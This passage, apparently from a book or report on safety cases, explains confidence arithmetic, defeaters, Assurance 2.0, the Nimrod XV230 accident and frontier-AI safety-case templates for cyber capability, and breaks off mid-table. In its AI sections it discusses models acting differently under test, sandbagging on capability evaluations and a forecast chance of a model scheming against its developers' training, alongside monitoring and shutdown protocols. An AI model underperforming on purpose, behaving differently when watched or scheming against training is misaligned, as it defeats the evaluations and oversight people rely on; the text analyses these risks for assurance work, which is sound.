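The ALARP calculations for the insulin pump assume figures such as 0.25 deaths per million pump-years, but a regulator also needs to know how far to trust those figures. *Confidence* is the degree of belief that a claim is true, which is different from the risk the claim describes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares it to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such predictions have been wrong one time in 20, the claim is that the day will be sunny and the confidence in that claim is 95%.

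### Paying for confidence

A small doubt about a safety analysis can add more to the expected risk than the risk the analysis claims. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the pump causes one death per million pump-years, but sees a 5% chance that the analysis contains a serious error and the true rate is 100. The expected rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 per million, almost six times the claimed rate. Checking the analysis enough to halve the doubt would lower the expected rate to about 3.5, while improving the design enough to halve the claimed risk would lower it only to about 5.5.

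Menon and colleagues note that extra confidence doesn't change a risk but can change the estimate of it, so it may be reasonable to weigh the cost of investigating a risk against the cost of reducing it. Some engineers extend ALARP this way and ask duty holders to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP), which means gathering evidence until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to its value. Menon and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this, or even on whether an ALARP calculation should use the expected risk or the worst case. For the pump, the worst case is 17 times the expected rate, so this choice could decide whether the maker has to fit an expensive safety measure.

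An author can also increase confidence in a claim by weakening it. A pump maker that cannot convincingly support a limit of one death per million pump-years may have strong evidence for a limit of ten, although the regulator might not accept a pump that dangerous.

### How doubts add up

Suppose a claim depends on ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and an assessor has 0.95 confidence in each. Her confidence in the whole depends on how the ten doubts are related:

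| Relation between the doubts | Confidence that all ten sub-claims are true |
|---|---|
| No two sub-claims can be false together | 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 |
| The sub-claims are independent | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 |
| If one sub-claim is false, all are | 0.95 |

An assessor who knows nothing about the relation can rely on a confidence of only 0.50. To reach 0.95 by either of the first two calculations, she would need a confidence of about 0.995 in each of the ten sub-claims, or about 0.9995 in each of a hundred.

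Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call the first calculation the sum of doubts and the second the product. They once proposed both for general use but no longer do. Both methods give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument and largely ignore why an argument's author used several sub-claims.

Sometimes the sub-claims are alternative reasons for believing the same thing. Suppose testing and a mathematical analysis each give 0.9 confidence that the pump's software calculates doses correctly, and either would be enough alone. If their possible errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so confidence rises to 0.99. If both rely on the same mistaken specification, confidence may stay at 0.9. Compared with independent errors, a shared cause of error raises confidence when every sub-claim must be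 true, because the doubts overlap, but lowers it when one line of evidence is meant to make up for another. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses different formulas for different relations between sub-claims.

### What testing can support

In the pump example, 300 successful trials of the cut-off circuit supported a failure rate of about 1 in 100. If the circuit fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, that chance is about 4.9%, so engineers say the trials bound the failure rate near 1% at 95% confidence. After *n* trials without a failure, the bound at that confidence is roughly 3/*n*.

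Strictly, the 95% describes the test, not the probability that the circuit is good. That probability also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. If she first considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, she would end up about 95% sure that the rate was below 1%, so the two readings almost agree in this case.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent, the testers notice every failure, and the test conditions represent actual use. That last requirement is a particular problem for an AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the maker then repaired the circuit, it could not delete the failure from the record and still count the earlier successes, because they belong to a different design.

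Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how quickly testing becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Supporting this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without failure, by the rule above, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

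Their argument also works in terms of belief. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate, and the assessor initially has no preference among the possible rates. After *t* hours without failure, the probability of another *s* hours without failure is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and about a 1 in 11 chance of surviving another 10,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

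Before testing begins, assessors have some evidence of reliability, such as how carefully the developers worked and how well their earlier products performed. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this evidence counts, but thought it far too weak to make up for what testing cannot show. An assessor who believes after a feasible test that a program fails only once per billion hours must have almost believed it before the test. This argument concerns what people can know about the program, which may in fact be that reliable.

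Redundancy can justify a much lower failure rate for the motor and its cut-off circuit together than for either alone, but multiplying their rates is valid only if they fail independently. That independence is hard to test because joint failures are so rare.

### Searching for reasons to doubt

Since testing rarely settles the matter, an author also has to argue that the evidence deserves trust. Hawkins keeps this *confidence argument* separate from the *risk argument*, which may contain only claims with a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. "The cut-off circuit stops the motor" is such a claim, but "the testers were competent" belongs in the confidence argument because a tester's incompetence doesn't directly cause an overdose. An assurance claim point, GSN's marker for a confidence argument, could link the pump's test report to an argument that the trials resembled home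 use. Hawkins wants confidence arguments only where a specific element needs one, since mixing everything together makes it hard to see how the designers controlled the risk.

He also has authors look for challenges earlier, after breaking a claim down by one level and before going further. Authors who wait until the diagram is complete have more reason to defend it.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of *defeater*, or reason to doubt part of an argument, illustrated here with the claim that the cut-off circuit fails at most once in 1,000 demands:

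| Kind | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Hospitals report 5 failures in 200 demands. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The test equipment recorded some failures as successes. |
| Undercutting | The inference from evidence to claim | The tests used new batteries, but wearers often use old ones. |

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, because people usually search for them without any system. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. This record is especially useful when the team dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can then check why.

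Barrett and colleagues doubt that a developer can review its own case impartially. They propose that the developer argue for safety while appointed opponents argue against it. The opponents should include colleagues outside the team and then third parties. As evidence, they cite an external review of a missile defence system, which found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer said the group found the risk partly because it had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

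Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed *eliminative argumentation* at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It bases confidence in a claim on the search for reasons the claim might be false. The safety case's author lists these reasons and tries to eliminate each one. Eliminating eight out of ten gives a score of "8|10", which is a count rather than an 80% probability, since one of the two remaining doubts could be fatal. The score also depends on how thorough the search was. A team that searches carelessly, finds two trivial doubts and eliminates both gets 2|2.

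Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a defeater should raise the assessor's confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer probably depends on whether she had already allowed for the problem. If she had lowered her confidence in the case because of possible battery problems, good results with old batteries should raise it. If she had never thought about batteries, raising the doubt and then removing it may leave her confidence unchanged.

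Some doubts about a safety case concern its reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) draws on real safety arguments, including ones for European airspace and a Swiss nuclear waste repository. The taxonomy includes circular reasoning, the omission of important evidence and the ambiguous use of words. Specialists prepared these published cases and still made such errors, so expertise in the system does not reliably prevent them.

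Barrett and colleagues' checklist for AI developers shows how the same mistakes might arise in AI safety cases. A case is circular if its evidence that a model lacks some ability comes from a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack it. It equivocates if "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker, has a stricter meaning in the higher claims than in the claims supporting them.

### Assurance 2.0

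Bloomfield and Rushby combine several of these ideas in a method called Assurance 2.0. Its standard is *indefeasibility*, which means the argument should be so well supported, and objections to it answered so thoroughly, that no credible new information would change the decision. The assessment has three stages.

The first is a positive case in which, as far as possible, the premises logically guarantee each conclusion. Where they do not, the author adds a *side-claim*, a condition that makes the step valid. For the Whatford press, the side-claim would be that the drive belts stop before a hand can reach them. It may be false, but a reviewer can see it and ask for evidence.

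Logic can't establish that the evidence is good enough, so assessors must also weigh it. They should ask both how strongly they now believe the claim and how much the evidence changed that belief. Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that the cut-off circuit is reliable. It then passes a test that all reliable circuits pass, along with 80% of unreliable ones. Her confidence rises only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80), or about 92%, and she held nearly all of it before the test. If only 5% of unreliable circuits passed, the same result would raise her confidence to over 99%.

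In the second stage, people search for defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, presents this search as a remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The team must refute each defeater, or change the argument or the system to deal with it. In the third stage, the team assesses any *residual doubts* and may accept them only if they pose negligible risk.

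A team may estimate a probability for the top claim only after the argument has passed the logical assessment, because a calculation can produce a plausible number from an argument that makes no sense.

### Tests of the methods for quantifying confidence

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which calculate the probability of a claim from the probabilities of the things it depends on. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which let an assessor divide her belief among "true", "false" and "don't know". The last used weighted averages.

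They reproduced each technique's published example where they could, then changed it to see whether the technique still gave sensible results. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. None of the other three had passed the test, because two had no worked example they could reproduce and the third's example was unsuitable.

In one type of counterexample, a technique hid missing or contrary evidence. For example, a simple average over 21 hazards, with perfect evidence for 20 and none for the last, is 95%, even though the last hazard might kill everyone on board. In another type, the result depended on arbitrary choices about the scope of hazards. With perfect evidence for three hazards and none for a fourth, the average is 75%. Splitting each of the first three into three smaller hazards raises it to 90%, although the evidence is unchanged. The remaining counterexamples were specific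 to particular techniques.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique with known counterexamples might still do better on average than unaided judgement, but say that its supporters need controlled experiments or historical studies to show this. They found little of either. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed steps of an argument. The technique's results differed from the students' judgements by roughly one category on a five-point scale, about as much as the students' own judgements varied when they repeated an assessment. The experimenters had apparently used the same data to tune the technique and to test it, and agreement with the students would not show that either the technique or the students were right.

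In another study, 13 of 21 safety experts who watched a presentation about a technique agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. They had no data on its accuracy, so they were guessing too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby still think numbers can be useful. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials took "fair chance" to mean different things, which contributed to the failure. A number would have exposed the disagreement. They also give a counterexample. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious qualitative concerns about the seals. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore argue only that numbers can help a team compare two arguments, find the weakest part of one, or decide how much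 evidence to drop for a less dangerous component.

They also report that their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That is an improvement, but a method can avoid every known counterexample and still give inaccurate results, so experiments are needed too.

### Applying the arithmetic to frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a template for an *inability argument*, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm, in this case cyberattacks. They expanded a branch about attacks of a kind nobody has seen before. Developers cannot test a model for these in advance, so the branch claims instead that the developer will need at most seven days to detect such an attack and take the model offline. It has three steps, and the probabilities are invented for illustration:

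| Step | Confidence, given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A further side-claim, that the steps follow each other without delay, has a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying the seven confidences gives about 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the sum of doubts doesn't guarantee any confidence above zero. To reach 95% by either method, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements. This figure is more informative than the 0.17 because it does not depend on the invented inputs. The branch is also only a small part of the whole case.

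The calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect. If detection took two days, the first claim would fail, but the developer would still meet the seven-day limit if staff then revised the safety case in three days. Barrett and colleagues also note that the same team and budget may serve all three steps, so the doubts are not independent. Under both methods, which Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend for general use, adding any uncertain claim lowers the total and so penalises a developer for being thorough. But no formula can make up for weak evidence that the developer would switch off a profitable model.

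Obtaining credible inputs was also difficult. Barrett and colleagues tried a *Delphi* process, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of each other's answers and revise their own. Instead of people, they used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing a role such as economist or futurist. They report that on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. They then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the template. The panel estimated that seven were each 62% to 73% likely to hold, and that there was a 19% chance of a model scheming to get round its developers' training.

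Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage because outsiders can reproduce the result. But 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Success on general forecasting questions also may not carry over to questions about AI security. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, with or without help from AI.

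The numbers were more useful for deciding what to investigate first. One defeater was that new types of attack had previously gone unnoticed for weeks, and another was that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. With the invented figures, refuting the first would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the second would raise it only to 0.20. The first would also take less effort to investigate, so the team should start there. This ranking is more robust than the totals, though it could also change with different inputs.

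The residual doubts posed the hardest problem. If the developer accepts that its monitoring may miss some new attacks, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of that risk, including how likely the attacks are and how much harm they could do. But the template relied on monitoring because nobody could describe these attacks in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, which would mean arguing that even an unforeseen attack would do only limited damage.

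## What the industrial record shows about safety cases

Writing a safety case takes money and engineers' time that a company could spend on other safety work, so the case has to do more good than that work would. The best test would compare organisations that differ only in whether they write safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little serious research on the question and consider the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The existing evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest, consists of accident investigations that examined a safety case closely, records of faults that people found while preparing or checking one, interviews with practitioners, and success stories.

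### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire began in a bay beside a fuel tank. A duct there carried hot air between the engines, which let the crew shut engines down and restart them in flight, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). The duct could reach 400 degrees, and leaked or overflowing fuel could touch it.

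The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes of the loss of XV230. His report, the Nimrod Review (2009), traces the danger to three design decisions: fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a branch to it in about 1979, and installing permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling.

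From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. The Nimrod's took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a project team at the Ministry of Defence the third, while the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review describes how the fatal hazard got past all three:

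1. BAE Systems recorded a fire from the duct as hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. It left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were unresolved.
3. The ministry's team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them.
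4. The ministry's team then classified the outstanding hazards itself, and called H73 "Tolerable".

The officer who had led the ministry's team told the inquest that an explosion in the bay had been graded "improbable" at a meeting in August 2004, and admitted that the grade should have been higher. The source is a press report copied into a pilots' forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion*.

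The hazard list did include a fire from the duct, but the argument failed because the risk assessment was wrong and people treated unfinished work as finished. Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. He adds in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed no one. Nobody at the Nimrod's base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

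Haddon-Cave concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He wrote this knowing where the fire had started, but the claim is plausible because fuel next to a very hot pipe is a fairly obvious hazard. The safety case was only one of several chances to prevent the accident. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20%, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review. If the replacement aircraft had not been late, XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006.

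### "Paper safety"

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod case was typical of a military regime that had produced "paper safety", documents that reassure people without reducing the risk. Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft wrote long safety cases, partly to justify their invoices. These consultants gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as originally designed, without accounting for how they had aged. Auditors checked the process rather than the content. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* quotes the review's warning that people may treat a safety case as a "paper 'vault'" where they can deposit risks and forget them.

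Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints several years earlier, at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector told him that hiring outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness said that auditors followed the paperwork instead of checking what happened in practice. Since two inquiries in different industries found the same faults, the Nimrod team was probably not a rare exception. But both inquiries followed accidents, so they can't show how common paper safety is among systems that haven't had one.

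The review also criticises "outsized" GSN charts. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave warned that a GSN author who sets out to prove a system "fault free" may fit the logic to that answer. This warning applies equally to prose, because any author can decide on the conclusion in advance. He also warned that people find complexity comforting, and said he had seen GSN drawings that were yards long. He wrongly described GSN as fault-tree analysis.

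Kelly had described a more specific pitfall. The rules of GSN allow an author to claim that "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the hazard log as the solution. But if the log resembled the Nimrod's, a reviewer would have to open it to learn that 40% of the hazards were unresolved.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the military:

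- rename them "risk cases", because they should be about managing risk rather than assuming safety;
- write them in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers;
- keep them succinct, proportionate and easy to understand;
- define a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

Under the new definition, the author must still confirm something, so renaming the document would not have removed the temptation to assume the answer. Writing it in-house would have brought in people who knew that Nimrods leaked fuel. But Kelly also points out that a safety case needs somebody skilled at challenging it, and the author's colleagues may be reluctant to. The military kept both the method and the old name, and the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3* describes the safety case regime as good practice.

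A later check did find a similar fault. In September 2010, ministry staff validating BAE Systems' safety case for the MRA4, the Nimrod's intended successor, found a hot air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line. The source is again a press report copied onto a pilots' forum, under the title *Nimrod MRA.4*. By then the staff knew to look for this hazard, so the discovery is weak evidence that such checks find unfamiliar hazards.

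### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and Hawkins notes that they echo Haddon-Cave's. Her argument about confirmation bias can be put in four steps:

1. The author of a safety case sets out to show that the system is safe.
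2. People who set out to show something tend to look for evidence in its favour and to discount evidence against it.
3. The safety case will therefore tend to understate the danger.
4. The regulator who reads it adopts the author's way of thinking instead of acting as an opponent, so the review doesn't correct the error.

If all four steps are right, a safety case can make everyone more confident without making the system safer. The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" fits the first three steps well but the fourth less well, because QinetiQ could hardly have been misled by the reasoning in reports it had not read.

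The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes another problem with safety cases, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

Leveson's alternative is to design safety in from the start. In her lecture *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, she proposes that engineers concentrate on enforcing constraints on the whole system's behaviour rather than on preventing components from failing. For the Nimrod, one constraint might have been that fuel must never touch a surface hot enough to ignite it. Engineers would then have looked for every way of breaking that constraint, including an overflow during refuelling in which each component worked as designed. People doing this work succeed by finding dangers, so confirmation bias should do less harm.

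Habli and colleagues reply that some criticisms of safety cases rest on a false premise, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of development. The method's founders wanted authors to develop the case alongside the design. That describes the method fairly, but the Nimrod and Tornado safety cases both came decades after the aircraft were designed. Habli and colleagues accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

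Others doubt that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. In a 2014 debate among engineers on the System Safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace don't "suffer from it in spades". Another participant argued that any regulatory regime is vulnerable. In the thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one professional wrote that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. These are one person's impressions, and the bias would be less of a problem if experienced people could easily notice it. Judging by the replies, other regimes probably have the bias too, but it remains unclear whether an explicit argument for safety makes it worse.

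The most practical reply to Leveson is to build opposition into the process by searching for defeaters and appointing opponents, which largely concedes her diagnosis. One summary of the mailing-list debate likewise concludes that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. Leveson's method is also compatible with a safety case, since an author could cite the constraint analysis as evidence. The main difficulty in using both is finding enough engineers' time.

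### What researchers have measured

NASA commissioned some of the most thorough work on whether the method succeeds. It uses the broader term *assurance case*, which covers security and other properties as well as safety. After a first report describing twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, examined publications and interviewed practitioners. Habli and colleagues list the seven claims that emerged:

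| Subject | Claim about assurance cases |
|---|---|
| Success | They are successful where suitable. |
| Coverage | They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. |
| Responsibility | They allocate it better than earlier practice did. |
| Information | They organise it more effectively than conventional methods. |
| Modern certification | They address its challenges. |
| Efficiency | They offer an efficient path to certification. |
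| Due diligence | They are a practical, robust way to establish it. |

None of the seven is a claim that systems with assurance cases have fewer accidents. The first would also be hard to refute, because a supporter could describe any failure as an unsuitable use. Habli and colleagues point out that the interviewees were reporting on their own work, and that the publications contain very little systematic empirical research. They say that published accounts of big projects that succeeded with safety cases are little more than detailed anecdotes.

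A smaller question, whether GSN helps reviewers find flaws, would be easier to test. Researchers could plant flaws in a safety argument, give some reviewers a GSN version and others a prose version, and count the flaws each group finds. No one seems to have published such an experiment. The studies of fallacies in published safety cases had no comparison group.

Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that in experiments with master's students, tables conveyed security risks better than diagrams made of icons. This gives some reason for caution about diagrams in safety cases, though the result may not carry over to GSN, whose boxes contain full sentences. It is also unclear whether more formal arguments would help. Graydon (2015) warns that putting an argument into formal logic may reduce its benefits by limiting the audience to people who can read logic.

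Habli and colleagues worry that their field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". Researchers keep producing notations and tools for simplified versions of industry's problems, and have reported very little reuse of argument patterns between organisations. Companies miss an improvement if they ignore a good method, but may make their practice worse if they adopt an untested one. Automation, for example, could remove a benefit of safety cases, which may be useful precisely because writing them forces engineers to understand their system. Researchers often treat this manual work as a weakness.

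### Why accident figures cannot settle the question

The first difficulty in comparing accidents before and after an industry adopts safety cases is that disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases halve the rate. The chance of a decade without a disaster rises only from 37% to 61%, so a decade without one would be unsurprising either way. Ruling out the old rate at 95% confidence would take 30 years without a disaster. Even if safety cases had halved the rate, the industry would have only a 22% chance of going that long without one.

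Timing also distorts the comparison. Governments often introduce a regime because of a disaster, so the earlier period includes at least that one, and the later period will tend to look better even if nothing has changed. Governments also rarely introduce safety cases on their own. After Piper Alpha, Cullen recommended many other changes, and the disaster itself probably made managers more careful.

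Comparing companies would require two with similar systems, staff and regulators. Running two assurance methods on the same project would be better, but Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would pay for the duplication. Minor incidents are common enough to measure, but they often have different causes from disasters.

By the same reasoning, the loss of one Nimrod doesn't show that safety cases cause accidents, and the aircraft had flown with the dangerous duct for decades before it had a safety case.

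### What a newcomer industry can expect

The record gives some reason to expect that preparing a safety case will uncover some faults, provided the people preparing it can change the system. The best evidence comes from the offshore operator that discovered missing shutdown valves while writing its case and fixed the problem. That was a real improvement whatever happened to accident rates, although a hazard analysis without a safety case might have led to it too. Nobody has measured the overall benefit, so a new industry has no basis for assuming that a safety case can replace other precautions.

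It should also expect paper safety, particularly where an organisation is short of money or time and already believes its system is safe. Two simple rules, neither of which depends on the notation, might have stopped the Nimrod case: a case can't be approved while it still has open hazards, and nobody can sign a report they haven't read.

Safety cases may be more useful for new technology than for old. Habli and colleagues hypothesize that a clearer and more rigorous argument would do little for the wheel-braking software of a piloted airliner but would reduce safety incidents with software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously. Engineers already have established ways to assure braking software, but they would have to work out what could go wrong with the taxiing software. The hypothesis is encouraging for developers of frontier AI, but it is untested. These developers could begin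 collecting evidence with little effort by recording every change they make to a system because of its safety case and checking whether reviewers notice deliberately planted errors.

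## AI safety cases based on missing capabilities and on safeguards against misuse

Before anyone wrote a safety case for frontier AI, developers released their models on the unstated argument that the models were not capable enough to cause a disaster. In 2024 researchers wrote that argument as a safety case. In cybersecurity, the argument no longer works for the most capable models, so their developers have to base their case on safeguards against misuse instead.

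### The proposals of 2024

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the possible arguments into four classes:

| Class | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. |
| Control | The system could not cause one, given the measures that restrict it. |
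| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe. |

They expected developers to move down this list as systems became more powerful. They thought an inability argument could justify a lot of confidence, but rated it weak for very powerful systems. For instance, a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities.

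In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wrote that a safety case should contain a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They sketched an inability case for a model open to anyone with a free account. Its objective is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Its scope includes a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Once these improvements use up the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

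The sketch is only an illustration, and by Littlewood and Strigini's argument about testing, no feasible set of tests could support the figure of 1 in 10 million in its objective. The more detailed template that followed uses the phrase "no unacceptable cyber risk" instead of a number, because its designers thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably.

### The cyber template, claim by claim

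That template comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks in CAE, the notation of claims, arguments and evidence. In shortened form, with the original labels:

```
C1.1: The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  C2.1: It poses none through conventional attacks.
    C3.1: It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a
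          cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting
          weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
      C4.1: It stays below the threshold on tasks about finding
            weaknesses.
        C7.1: The test results were below the threshold.
        C7.x: The tests drew out the model's full ability.
          C8.1: The testers tried hard enough.
          C8.2: The model did not underperform on purpose.
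      C4.2: It stays below the threshold on tasks about
            exploiting weaknesses.
      C4.x: The tasks and thresholds are adequate.
    C3.x: The developer has chosen the right risk models.
  C2.2: It poses none through novel attacks.
    Evidence: monitoring, revision protocol, emergency protocol
  C2.x: Every attack is either conventional or novel.
```

C3.1 describes one *risk model*, a combination of an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. A real safety case would have several. The developer must cover at least the easiest attacks, on the theory that an AI model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may need a national cybersecurity authority's help to choose which risk models to cover.

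**Proxy tasks.** The developer tests the model on safe tasks that should predict success in a real attack, because letting it attack a real power station is not an option. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must retrieve a hidden string of text from a practice system.

The threshold should ideally come from experiments with people. Suppose that, using only internet search, apprentices solve 60% of the tasks and non-experts solve 20%. If non-experts who also use the model solve 25%, the model has not raised them to apprentice level. But volunteers may not be as determined as criminals, and a developer eager to release a model might choose tasks that the model does badly.

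**Elicitation.** A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts. Under the strictest standard for C8.1, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and scaffolding until further effort brings little improvement. They also *fine-tune* the model, training it further on human examples of the task. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues point out that even this can miss an ability, because the model might be able to do the task in a way that the examples don't show.

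C8.2 concerns *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of it. They again rely mainly on fine-tuning to guard against it.

Ten failures in a row can also result from luck. They are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 26%, and an attacker can try more than ten times.

### From failed tests to low risk

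The step from the test results to C1.1 needs four premises:

1. The tests drew out the model's full ability.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks could not give the help described in the risk model.
3. A model that can't help with the easiest attacks can't help with harder ones.
4. Novel attacks will not cause unacceptable harm.

The third premise would be reasonable for human attackers, who usually learn easy skills before hard ones. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail an apprentice-level exercise and still be useful to an expert, so the developer should also test some harder risk models.

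C3.1 also covers only an attacker's skill. A model would pass if it let an attacker attack a hundred targets instead of one without changing his skill. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to further research.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest allowing for such errors with a *margin of safety*, which means also testing the model on much easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails those as well, a modest mistake about prompts or thresholds matters less.

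### The claim without an argument

Feakins and colleagues object that the fourth premise, claim C2.2, rests on evidence without an argument. The evidence is monitoring for new kinds of attack, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

One could reply that Goemans and colleagues give the reasoning in their text, though not in the diagram. Developers can't test for attacks nobody has imagined, so they watch for them and withdraw the model if necessary. GSN, at least, also allows evidence to support a claim directly.

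This answers the complaint about notation, but spelling out the reasoning reveals a bigger problem. The three items support, at best, the claim that harm from novel attacks will be brief. C2.2 also requires the premise that the developer will respond before the harm becomes unacceptable. A protocol shows that the developer has a plan, but not that the plan is fast enough.

Goemans and colleagues themselves list slow detection and the commercial cost of a shutdown as defeaters for this missing premise. By expanding this branch into timed steps, Barrett and colleagues in effect supplied the argument that Feakins and colleagues had found missing. The emergency protocol is useless if the developer has published the model for download, because other people have copies.

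### Why inability arguments expire

AISI measures cyber ability partly with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. The results changed quickly during 2026:

| Reported | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
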